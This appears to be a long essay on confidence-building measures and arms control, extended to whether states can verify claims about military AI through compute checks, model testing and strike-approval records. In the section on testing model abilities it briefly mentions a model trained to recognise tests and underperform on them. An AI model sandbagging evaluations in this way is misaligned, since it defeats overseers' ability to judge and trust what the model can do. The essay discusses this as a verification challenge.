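On 6 November, the committee adopted Pakistan's regional text on confidence-building without a vote. India, Pakistan's rival, allowed this, but the same day it cast the only vote against another Pakistani text, on regional limits on conventional weapons. That text passed by 171-1-3.

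Two texts on space went to a vote on 4 November. Russia and China sponsored the one on transparency and confidence-building, and the United States voted against it. Britain sponsored the one on responsible behaviour, and Russia and China voted against it. Russia, China and the United States all say they want to reduce the risk of conflict in space, but each side rejects the other's proposal.

Their reasons had little to do with launch notices. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025), the United States objected that the Russian and Chinese text promoted a draft treaty on weapons in space that neither defined such a weapon nor provided a way to check compliance. It also said the sponsors had disregarded its proposed changes. Cuba opposed the British text because it thought voluntary rules distract from the goal of a binding treaty. Pakistan, which abstained, said voluntary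 measures had helped lead to binding ones in the past, but complained that Britain looked only at how states behave and not at what their weapons can do.

A text on confidence-building therefore seems easiest to adopt when it is general and its sponsors attach nothing else to it, but a general text leaves others to work out the practical details.

### What the lasting measures have in common

Researchers and diplomats often mention four conditions for success: both sides benefit, other states can observe the relevant events, officials meet regularly, and taking part places little burden on states. The table compares the seven measures on these points.

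| Measure | Main benefit | What others can observe | Regular contact | Effort | Recent state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea | Fewer collisions for both navies | Ships and aircraft, directly | Yearly meetings planned | Low | In force, with breaches |
| Vienna Document | Warning of an attack | Troops and tanks, through inspections | Frequent OSCE meetings | High | Russia has withheld data since 2023 |
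| Arms register | Warning of a build-up | The other party's report of a sale | Occasional expert reviews | Medium | United States ordered to leave |
| Military expenditures | Warning of a build-up | Published budgets | Occasional expert reviews | Medium | Well below its peak |
| Biological declarations | Fewer suspicions, better national controls | Buildings and papers, but not purpose | Yearly meetings | Medium, with help available | Record of 113 in 2024 |
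| Space measures | Fewer collisions and surprises | Movements, but not purpose | No fixed schedule | Varies | No yearly count |
| Cyber directory | Someone to call | Whether contacts reply | Test messages and exercises | Very low | About 120 states |

Mutual benefit seems to matter most to whether a confidence-building measure works. Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the US and Soviet navies both gained whenever their ships met without colliding. A state that reports its tank imports to the UN Register of Conventional Arms gets nothing in return unless its rivals report too, and even then it may learn only what its intelligence service already knew.

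Confidence-building measures benefit from covering events that others can observe, but that is not enough to make them work. The Vienna Document covered the most visible activities and still broke down. Biological declarations have increased even though nobody can observe a laboratory's purpose. Meetings don't guarantee success either. OSCE delegates met throughout the winter before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The yearly naval meetings were useful because the officers who attended could change how their captains behaved.

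The effort a confidence-building measure requires explains much of why states do or don't take part, but less about how well the measure works. The cyber directory takes little effort and is popular, but it is still almost untested in a crisis.

The biological case suggests a fifth condition, that somebody has the job of helping states take part. The BWC's support unit has only four posts, but it runs an electronic platform for declarations and supports training. Comoros joined the treaty in February 2025, and by July its officials were attending a national workshop that covered preparing a declaration. Japan encourages new participants to start with the forms they already have information for and add the others later.

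The support unit lists 13 treaty members in the Middle East that have sent in biological declarations in at least three of the past five years. One of them, the State of Palestine, has no vote in the General Assembly. The other 12, including Iran, Iraq, Libya and Saudi Arabia, all abstained on the arms register in 2025. These governments seem to accept sharing information through a scheme that reveals little about their armed forces and comes with some help, and to resist one that would list their weapons but not Israel's nuclear arsenal.

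Seven cases are too few to properly separate the effects of these conditions, particularly since the cheapest measures also tend to be the least intrusive. A state deciding whether to join probably considers cost and intrusiveness together.

### Do they work only between states that want calm?

Critics argue that confidence-building measures work only between governments that are already on good terms and so hardly need them. Hostile governments, they say, ignore hotline calls that friendly ones would answer. On this view, the measures result from good relations and do little to cause them.

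Russia's conduct in 2022 is strong evidence for this, and so is China's. In August of that year, China cancelled maritime safety talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The talks were meant to prevent accidents between ships and aircraft, and China cancelled them just as the risk was rising. It did not let them resume until 2024. Stopping the talks allowed China to show anger with little immediate harm to itself.

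The Incidents at Sea Agreement is evidence against the critics. US Navy Secretary John Warner and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed it during President Nixon's visit to Moscow, weeks after Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships were unloading supplies. The two countries kept the agreement through almost two more decades of rivalry.

Under a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of those facilities every 1 January since 1992. They have done so through repeated crises, including in 2002, when both armies were massing on the border after an attack on India's parliament. However, neither country can be sure that the other's list is complete.

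The critics are right that confidence-building measures don't work on a government that has decided to attack, or that thinks it gains from keeping its rival nervous. The Vienna Document, for example, could help a state that feared an accidental war, but not one that had chosen to fight. Rivals don't have to like each other for such measures to work, though. They need only share an interest in avoiding one event, such as a collision between warships, while they compete over everything else.

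Even a shared interest doesn't guarantee that officials will use a confidence-building measure. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan during what it later called routine maintenance. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody. Neither government wanted a war, and the two armies had a hotline for emergencies, but India gave no immediate warning. It publicly acknowledged the accident only two days later, after Pakistan had announced it.

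## Why is openness about military AI costly to the states that practise it?

Even armed forces that want calm have a reason to hesitate before explaining an accident like India's. To explain convincingly how a missile left its launcher during maintenance, an air force has to reveal something about how its launch system works and can fail. That would reassure a neighbour that wants to avoid war, but it would also help one planning an attack.

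The main theoretical account of this problem comes from two political scientists. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom agree to limit their weapons when they would save so much money by doing so. Their argument has five steps:

1. Arming is expensive. If two rivals could negotiate the result that an arms race would produce anyway, both would be better off without the race.
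2. Each rival is tempted to cheat. The temptation grows with the speed at which it could build the banned weapon and with the difference the weapon would make.
3. Fear of cheating does not explain the lack of agreements by itself, because a state can let its rival look. With enough access, the rival would notice cheating at once and would not need to trust anyone.
4. Looking reveals other things too. Inspectors who search a base for banned missiles also learn how to attack the base.
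5. The rival cannot credibly promise to ignore what it has learned. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to expose cheating, but not so much that it exposes weaknesses. If the least openness that would expose cheating is more than a state can safely allow, there is no agreement.

States do not need inspections when satellites and spies can reveal enough. The naval powers limited their battleships in 1922 and 1930 without inspections, because nobody can hide a battleship under construction. They did not agree on limits for aircraft. Factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers, so inspectors would have had to go inside them, and Britain feared they would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

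Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and a thorough search had to include the presidential palaces. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had reportedly used earlier inspections to contact plotters. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was still hiding something, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

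These cases fit the theory well, but officials who cite security may be protecting something else. In the 1980s Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were resisting missile inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence, and they then accepted limited inspections in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Americans also decided that they could not accept the "anytime anywhere" inspections they had proposed. A defence ministry that withholds a report on an AI accident could be protecting security or hiding incompetence, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

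Coe and Vaynman write about limits on weapons, so their theory applies only partly to confidence-building measures. A state that publishes a voluntary declaration has less reason to cheat because it has no limit to break. But an enemy can use the information just as much.

### A worked example

Coe and Vaynman use algebra. The numbers below are an invented illustration and do not come from their work.

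Suppose that two rivals are considering an agreement that would save each of them $10 billion a year. A state that cheats gains $6 billion a year whether or not it is caught, but loses $12 billion if it is. If the chance of detection is p, the expected gain from cheating is 6 − 12p billion dollars. This is zero when p is 0.5, so the chance of detection must reach 50 per cent to deter cheating.

Openness, m, runs from 0 for a closed state to 1 for one that shows inspectors everything. It costs 20m in lost security. How much detection it buys depends on the weapon:

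- **Tanks** are large and easy to recognise, so detection is 2m, up to certainty. The states need m = 0.25, which costs 5. Each keeps half of its saving of 10, and the agreement holds.
- **Software** is harder to judge, so detection is only 0.8m. The states need m = 0.625, which costs 12.5. That is more than the agreement saves, so it fails.

The software agreement would save as much money as the one on tanks, and cheating is no more tempting. It fails only because inspectors have to see much more. The table shows three changes, any one of which would make the agreement workable.

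| Case | Openness needed | Security cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 0.25 | 5 | 5 |
| Software | 0.625 | 12.5 | −2.5 |
| Software, if each side's own intelligence adds 20 percentage points of detection | 0.375 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Software, if openness costs 12m | 0.625 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Software, if cheating gains only 4 | 0.42 | 8.3 | 1.7 |

Coe and Vaynman suggest remedies that correspond to the first two changes. Better sensors or a free press in the other country would let a state see more without anyone's permission. A third party could make openness less risky by inspecting everything and reporting only whether a state complies, but Iraq's experience shows why a state might not trust it.

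The last row is the most relevant to confidence-building. A state gains little by breaking a promise to report stray drones within ten minutes, so its rival can accept the promise with less proof than it would need for a ban on targeting software.

The example simplifies the harm from openness, which no state knows in advance. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies Coe and Vaynman's theory to agreements on advanced AI and warns that a rival can store today's data and analyse it later with better AI. A cautious government will therefore assume the worst and release less. That leaves its rival with more doubts, so the rival asks for more access, which makes the government more cautious still.

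### Two scales for dual-use technology

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) rate technologies on two scales to explain why some require much more openness than others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. Integration is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy.

When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to see more, as with the software in the example. When a technology is widely used, each inspection also reveals more about unrelated weapons and products, so the cost rises above 20m. Vaynman and Volpe applied the scales to 24 weapons technologies and the attempts to control them.

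| Military and civilian uses | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and artillery: agreement possible with few or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Production of nuclear material: agreement possible with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology and satellites today: the "dead zone" |

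States have reached almost no arms control agreements in the dead zone. The exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

A technology's position on these scales can change. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and nuclear missiles with the same boosters from similar pads, and talks on a missile freeze failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger. American analysts could tell them apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this more to better spy satellites than to the changes in the missiles and rockets. Both probably helped, but they suggest different policies for AI. Governments could wait for better ways to observe it, or change how armies deploy it so that military systems are easier to recognise.

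AI was not among the 24 technologies, because Vaynman and Volpe included only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. In their conclusion, they predict that AI will fall in the dead zone. The crop sorter and the vehicle finder suggest that they were right about distinguishability, since converting one into the other requires new pictures but no new factory. Even a rival that obtained such a model would have trouble judging it. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that a model's weights and code give no outward sign of whether it will escalate a conflict. The best clue to whether a model is military is where it runs. A vehicle finder connected to an army's drones is easier to identify than the same model on a laptop.

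The evidence on integration has become stronger since 2023. In January 2026 the Pentagon, now called the US Department of War (2026), set out its "AI-first" strategy in a memorandum signed by Pete Hegseth. The memorandum called for giving three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models at every classification level. The projects range from office work to planning campaigns and carrying out attacks. A foreign inspector examining the department's use of AI would therefore learn a little about almost everything it does.

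"AI" is a broad label, though, and openness is easier for some uses than for others. An armed drone boat, for example, doesn't look much like a civilian ferry. Software that sorts missile warnings has few uses, which should make inspections more acceptable, but inspectors would be close to some of a country's most closely guarded secrets. A technology with few uses can therefore be riskier to show to a rival than that number suggests.

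For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe advise states to manage behaviour instead of capabilities. A navy can see whether another navy's drone kept its distance without reading the drone's code. But states can then respond only after somebody has broken the rule. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, similarly finds that less intrusive arms control measures are the easiest to transfer to AI.

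Vaynman and Volpe have also proposed making military AI easier to recognise. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, they call for a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would give military AI distinct hardware, watermarks or safety protocols. They argue that companies would join to win government business and avoid exclusion from valuable markets.

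The American strategy does the opposite. Hegseth ordered officials to get the latest models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. When soldiers and accountants use the same model, it is harder to tell military AI from civilian AI. A cartel would have to persuade armies to accept separate systems, and probably some delay.

### Rivals can copy or counter what they see

Sharing a copy of a trained model gives a rival the model itself, which is more than it would get from a photograph of a tank, and the owner can't take the copy back. The United States would also give away an advantage by publishing its operational data. Hegseth's memorandum lists two decades of this data among America's main advantages and says that no other military can replicate it.

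A rival needs much less information to counter a system than to copy it. For example, an enemy that knew that Maven struggled in bad weather could exploit that weakness without seeing its code.

Even a published policy can reveal a weakness, although governments can usually publish policies and incidents without revealing capabilities. Lorvia declared that a patrol drone returns to base after losing contact for more than 60 seconds. A smuggler who reads this knows how long to jam the signal to send the drone home. The neighbouring army needs to know that a drone that loses contact will turn back, but probably not the exact time limit, so Lorvia could publish the rule without the number.

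States can edit incident reports in the same way. If an army struck the wrong building because of an outdated database entry, an enemy would learn little from its report about how to hide a missile launcher.

Daley warns that a long series of harmless records can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. This is a reason for some caution about publishing incident reports. But Daley is concerned with detailed records of computing, and an army that publishes three or four incident reports a year gives analysts far less to work with.

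### The software changes after the declaration

A declaration of tanks stays roughly accurate for a year. Hegseth wants the armed forces to gather feedback on AI "within days not years" and to send out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. If states declared AI models on the schedule of the biological declarations, information about a model used in January could be 15 months old when submitted, and by then an army on Hegseth's timetable might have replaced the model several times.

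Testing standards can also change quickly. The memorandum created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by law, and it lists testing as a possible obstacle. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that the department now treats barriers in testing and data sharing as "operational risks". If the Pentagon published its testing standards, other governments could not be sure which ones it had since waived.

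An outdated declaration can be worse than none. If an undeclared update makes Lorvia's drones start waiting five minutes before they turn back, the neighbour may conclude that Lorvia lied.

Governments can avoid much of this by declaring commitments that should still hold after a software update, such as a rule that patrol drones fly unarmed or a promise to repeat a legal review after certain changes. Lorvia would then only need to tell its neighbour when such a commitment changed.

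This reduces the paperwork, but Lorvia's engineers would still have to test whether each update keeps the drones within the published rule. An army that wants new models within a month may resent the delay, although it would presumably want to check anyway that its drones still return to base.

### Companies hold much of the knowledge

A ministry that buys a finished military AI system may be unable to disclose which pictures the supplier trained it on or which tests it failed, because the ministry itself doesn't know. According to ABC News, Robin Geiss of UNIDIR told reporters in October 2026 that companies' decisions about design and development determine whether military AI is reliable and predictable.

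Companies also act on their own schedule. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can write rules, for instance by deciding whether and how to release a model. A government might declare its military AI in good faith and find a month later that a supplier has released a much more capable system to everyone, including the government's enemies.

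Divided ownership makes it easier to avoid questions, because neither the company nor the military has to give a full account while the other holds part of the answer. After the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir said it was not responsible for the data in Maven, and the Pentagon withheld its findings.

Suppliers also want secrecy, because they worry about competitors as well as foreign armies. During the negotiations on the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. States still agreed on a treaty with inspections, so commercial secrecy need not prevent openness, though it will probably affect the terms.

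A government that is a large customer can also buy the right to information about the systems it uses. In his memorandum, Hegseth tells programme managers to obtain enough documentation for another company to connect new components without the main contractor's help. The purpose is speed, but a government that can demand these documents can also demand test results and incident records. The contract gives this information only to the government, which must still decide whether to publish it.

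Another clause in the memorandum may make the Pentagon's limits on its use of AI harder to see. Within 180 days, it required the department to allow "any lawful use" in contracts for AI services and to use models free of company policies that might restrict lawful military applications. When a company's public usage policy applies to an army, outsiders can read what the army has agreed not to do with the model. Under the new clause, they would have to rely on the department's statements.

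### The fear of falling behind

Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and said the department must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. The Arms Control Association links the American vote against the 2025 resolution on military AI to President Trump's call to win a race for global dominance in AI.

Governments that favour restraint feel the same pressure. At the REAIM summit in Spain in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma", according to a Reuters report in Dawn. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit initially endorsed its 20 principles. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, later counted 40, compared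 with more than 60 for the 2024 summit's document and more than 50 for the 2023 one. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the 2026 text. Fear of falling behind may have contributed to the decline, as may the change of government in Washington.

Some American analysts think that restraint would help only China. The American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that China is behind in foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products) and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. NIPP also considers it a mistake to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. On monitoring, Daley argues that a country that expects its lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to give its rival early warning of what it is building.

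These are serious arguments against limits on AI, and perhaps against sharing details of the most advanced models, but they are weaker against more modest kinds of openness. For example, the Pentagon could publish how many people check its targets without slowing its development of AI.

Some disclosures benefit a state whether or not others reciprocate, so they don't pose a prisoner's dilemma. If Lorvia tells its neighbour that its patrol drones are unarmed, a nervous border guard is less likely to shoot one down.

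### When openness pays

Coe and Vaynman assume that a state will reveal any information that helps it, with or without an agreement. Governments do this when they want to deter an enemy. In January 2026 the Department of War promised in a press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, to extend America's lead and make it the "undisputed AI-enabled fighting force". The boast carries little risk because a rival can't use it to defeat any particular system. It is also not very informative, since a country with much weaker AI could make the same claim. Showing a system at work would be more convincing but would give the rival time to prepare for it.

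The assumption that governments hide only what would harm them to reveal seems too optimistic, because officials also keep harmless things secret out of habit or to avoid blame, as the Soviet generals did. India would probably have gained from telephoning Pakistan at once in 2022. A yearly form or a named contact point can therefore help by prompting officials to reveal things that were never worth hiding.

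Openness can also reassure a rival that might otherwise attack. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. They also recognised that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, giving it less reason to attack. The inspectors would learn little about the rest of the West German army, because nuclear technology had few other uses. A country that opened its military AI to inspection would risk revealing much more, because AI has many other uses.

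Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, considers how states might discourage attacks on each other's work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. He thinks that transparency and shared technology can reduce a rival's suspicions but may also improve the rival's ability to attack. Foreign governments tend to trust actions more than words, and a reputation changes slowly. Mueller therefore favours measures that reassure without creating a weakness, such as dialogue about shared risks.

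In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do. A faster and more transparent race might be safer than a slow and secretive one. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is itself dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety. A government could accept Kreps's case for transparency but not for speed, though a state in a hurry may be the least willing to explain what it is doing.

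Mueller also advises a country that leads in AGI not to oversell its military potential when its rival feels insecure. The Pentagon's press release is about military AI in general, but it carries a similar risk. Chinese officials who read that America's lead will soon be undisputed may be deterred, or they may move faster and disclose less.

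## Can other states check what a government says about its military AI?

Whether Chinese officials should believe the Pentagon's claims about its AI depends partly on what they can check. A government can make claims about how much computing power it used to train a model, what the model can do, and how its forces use it (for example, that a human approves every strike). Researchers have made the most progress on verifying claims about computing power, though nearly all of that work concerns large data centres. They have made the least progress on verifying use in the field, which is what a neighbour facing armed drones most wants to know about.

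The UN's Scientific Advisory Board has also written a brief on verifying advanced AI. CADE's summary of it, *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, defines verification as independent confirmation of how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested its safety properly. The brief also mentions use, but a developer could demonstrate the other three before any army had the system.

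### How much computing power trained the model?

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, in buildings that need a lot of electricity. Foreign governments can spot many of these buildings with satellites, but it is much harder to find out what the chips inside are computing.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task in two. Inspectors have to confirm that a state's declared computing is what the state says it is. They also have to confirm that the state does no other large-scale computing, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. The working paper, from the American think tank RAND, proposes six largely independent methods:

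- security features inside the chips that record what the chips ran
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work.

Suppose that Lorvia, the imaginary country with the one-page declaration, says it trained a model for its army using 2 × 10^25 operations (single steps of arithmetic) in a data centre with 10,000 chips. Inspectors count the chips. If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the centre can do about 3.5 × 10^25 in 100 days, so the declared model accounts for a little under 60 per cent of that capacity. Power readings show whether the chips were idle the rest of the time. If they were busy, Lorvia has to explain what else they were doing.

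Lorvia could let inspectors check the declared training by handing over copies of the model saved partway through. The inspectors would pick a stretch of the training at random, repeat it on computers that both sides trust, and see whether they got the same result. If the analysis is confidential, they would see serial numbers, power readings and whether the results matched, but not the model.

Some checks are possible now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable today, though it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. The most demanding audits, with short-notice visits and destructive tests on sample chips, are not yet feasible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video walkthroughs in which an auditor tells the camera operator where to go. These confirm where the chips are, but not what they compute.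 *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. That would give inspectors raw evidence of what the centre did, but they would still have to work out whether the rules allowed it.

A state could try to evade these checks by hiding a data centre, spreading the training over many small sites, renting chips abroad or describing one computing job as another. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin School, assumes that developers will be able to spread training over several sites with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to cover small data centres too.

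A more basic problem is that much military AI needs very little computing. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and they acknowledge that small models may often be enough for narrow military purposes. Suppose retraining the crop sorter to find armoured vehicles takes 10^19 operations. One of Lorvia's 10,000 chips could do it in about seven hours, and no satellite or power meter would detect it.

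### Anthropic's 10^26 statement

Many proposed AI agreements rely on a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a state would have to let others check what it is doing. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less computing than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He also wrote that public estimates of the computing behind these models had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed most to recent progress.

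An agreement with a threshold of 10^26 would therefore have missed most of one leading company's models that year. Specialists misjudged that company's training even though it is American and sells its models to the public, so an intelligence agency could easily misjudge a rival government's secret military training.

The disclosure is a smaller problem for counting chips. At the speed assumed for Lorvia, 10^26 operations take about 32,000 chips running for 90 days, and 10^25 take about 3,200. Both figures are within the range that Baker and colleagues' methods cover. States could lower the threshold, but they would then have to inspect many more data centres, most with no connection to an army. Small violations would also be harder to distinguish from measurement errors.

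Better algorithms would keep making this worse. If developers learn to train an equally good model with a third of the computing, the number of chips needed falls from 32,000 to about 10,700. Two more improvements of the same size would reduce it to about 1,200.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure very bad news for agreements that depend on checking computing power. One such plan would publish advances in algorithms, assuming that monitors could watch every cluster big enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, publication helps secret projects. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models, not all, and that the strongest may have used more computing power. On this view, the relevant figure is the amount of computing power that the most dangerous abilities require. Nesov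 reads the statement correctly, but if training keeps needing less computing power, his point means only that the problem will arrive later.

Thresholds on training compute also have gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which examines how states could enforce such a threshold, covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics chips, and Harack and colleagues warn that the best consumer chips are nearly as capable. A state could also steal or buy a finished model instead of training one.

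Kaplan describes computing power as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Other states can check it to learn roughly which countries could train the largest models, but they would learn much less about what AI a particular army has.

### What can the model do?

The obvious way to check a claim about a model's abilities is to test the model. Anyone can do this with a public chatbot, but Baker and colleagues point out several limits. Public testing misses models that developers keep private, as armies usually do with theirs. A dishonest developer may recognise the test and have the system answer differently. A test score also does not explain how the model came to behave as it did.

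Harack and colleagues propose a way to test secret models, using a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. It might work like this:

1. Lorvia calculates a fingerprint of its model and gives it to the neighbour. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the model, but it does not reveal the model itself.
2. Lorvia sends the encrypted model to the neutral centre, and the neighbour sends a secret set of test pictures.
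3. The centre confirms that the model matches the fingerprint, runs the test and reports only the score.

The neighbour might learn that the model found 42 of 50 military vehicles, and Lorvia would never see the pictures. The report lists a roadmap for building such a centre as research still to be done.

Lorvia could cheat by submitting a weaker model than the one its army uses, or by training the model to do badly on anything that looks like a test. It could also retrain the model after the test, so proof that a model lacks an ability does not last long. A crop sorter that fails a test on armoured vehicles in the morning might pass it by the evening. Lorvia can more easily prove that its software has an ability, such as flying a drone home after losing contact, because it can show the neighbour a drone doing it.

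Companies have begun to discuss another measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Pachocki suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only once they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's figures.

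Loss depends on how good a model has become, however little computing that took, so it avoids part of the problem with compute thresholds. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ a lot in what they can do. Also, the measure is for language models, so it would not work for a vehicle finder.

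A recent assessment of a company shows how much an inspector may have to leave out. METR had a high level of access when it examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR was still allowed to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

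Anthropic voluntarily gave METR, an outside evaluator, access. A defence ministry would probably remove more from the inspector's report, and a rival government reading it would have to decide whether to trust the inspector as well as the ministry.

### Does a human approve every strike?

Suppose a state called Lorvia arms its drones and declares that an officer approves every strike. Its neighbours would now mostly have to trust that claim. Harack and colleagues note that states generally rely on their own systems to follow their own interpretation of the rules on AI weapons, and that other countries see very few of the details.

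Inspectors could examine a drone's hardware to confirm that the onboard software cannot fire without a signal from outside. They would see the wiring and the processor, and probably a good deal about the weapon that has nothing to do with the agreement. Lorvia could get around the restriction by having a computer at its base send the signal instead of an officer. The inspection would still be useful, because the drone would depend on a link to the base that an enemy could jam.

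Checking the software is harder, because Lorvia could install an update as soon as the inspectors left. Harack and colleagues suggest hardware that would reveal the fingerprint of the model on board, perhaps even from the wreckage of a drone. Nobody is known to have built such hardware. Another idea is to lock one model permanently to one device, but few armies would accept a model they could not update.

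A chip could also enforce a rule by itself. Consumer satellite-navigation receivers already shut down above certain speeds or altitudes so that nobody can use them to guide missiles. But an army is unlikely to buy a weapon that might switch itself off in battle.

The most practical method is to keep records. Each time a drone attacks, the system could save the picture the officer saw, the time it appeared and the time the officer approved the strike. Lorvia would immediately send a digital fingerprint of the record to a neutral body, but keep the record itself secret. A year later, reviewers would choose some strikes at random and ask for their records. If Lorvia had altered a record after sending its fingerprint, the two would not match.

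Checking a random sample of strike records would be fairly effective. If Lorvia made 400 strikes and 20 had no approval, a random sample of 50 would have about a 94 per cent chance of including at least one of the 20. If Lorvia left a strike out of its records, a neighbour that had seen the explosion could ask for the missing record.

But a fingerprint only shows that nobody changed the record later, not that the record was true. Software could generate the approvals, or an officer could press the button without looking. The recorded times would help a little, because 400 approvals of three seconds each would be hard to defend. But they would not show whether an officer who took two minutes was thinking about the target.

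According to Harack and colleagues, this approach needs no speculative technology, but human reviewers would learn about Lorvia's operations, staff and equipment. A computer could review the records instead if someone turned the laws of war into tests that software can apply, which they expect to be extremely difficult. Waiting several years before the review would make the information less sensitive. A delayed review might still discourage some abuses, but it would not help a neighbour during a crisis.

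### How soon could the checks work?

The table gives researchers' estimates, most of them from mid-2025.

| Check | Possible now? | Time needed or main obstacle | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection of data centres | Yes | Labour, and gaps between visits | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Largely | Nobody knows how well they would work | Baker and colleagues |
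| Monitoring devices outside the chips | No | Perhaps only several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
| New monitoring features inside chips | No | Several years before enough new chips are in use | Harack and colleagues |
| Rules on computing in data centres | No | A few years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| Proof of which model a weapon carries | No | Several years at best, and it may not be feasible | Harack and colleagues |
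| Rules on AI weapons generally | Very limited | Still limited after five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

The estimate of several months for monitoring devices looks optimistic. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around such devices, and the features inside chips, until researchers solve open problems that include how to design the devices and how to work out from the intercepted data exactly what a cluster ran. The forecast times also run from the start of a serious effort, which governments have to fund.

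Little of this carries over to drones. A data centre stays in one place, employs many people who might talk, and has power lines and network cables to monitor. None of this is true of a drone, and an army may own thousands of them. The fingerprints do carry over, and two of the ideas for checking weapons rely on them: hardware that reveals which model is on board, and the records of each strike.

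Technical estimates also leave out much of what worries armies. *How to Catch a GPU*, for example, sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. Harack and colleagues do consider politics, and they identify weapons as the area where secrecy makes it hardest to design acceptable checks.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

People who hope to verify agreements on AI often take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. The IAEA keeps accounts of nuclear material, inspects sites, runs cameras, takes environmental samples and studies satellite images. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that the agency's safeguards are meant to ensure that nuclear technology is not used for military purposes.

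That question differs from the one about Lorvia's drones. Nobody disputes that the drones are military, and the neighbour wants to know how the army uses them. A closer parallel is the series of treaties under which Washington and Moscow checked each other's missiles. The last of these, New START, expired in February 2026.

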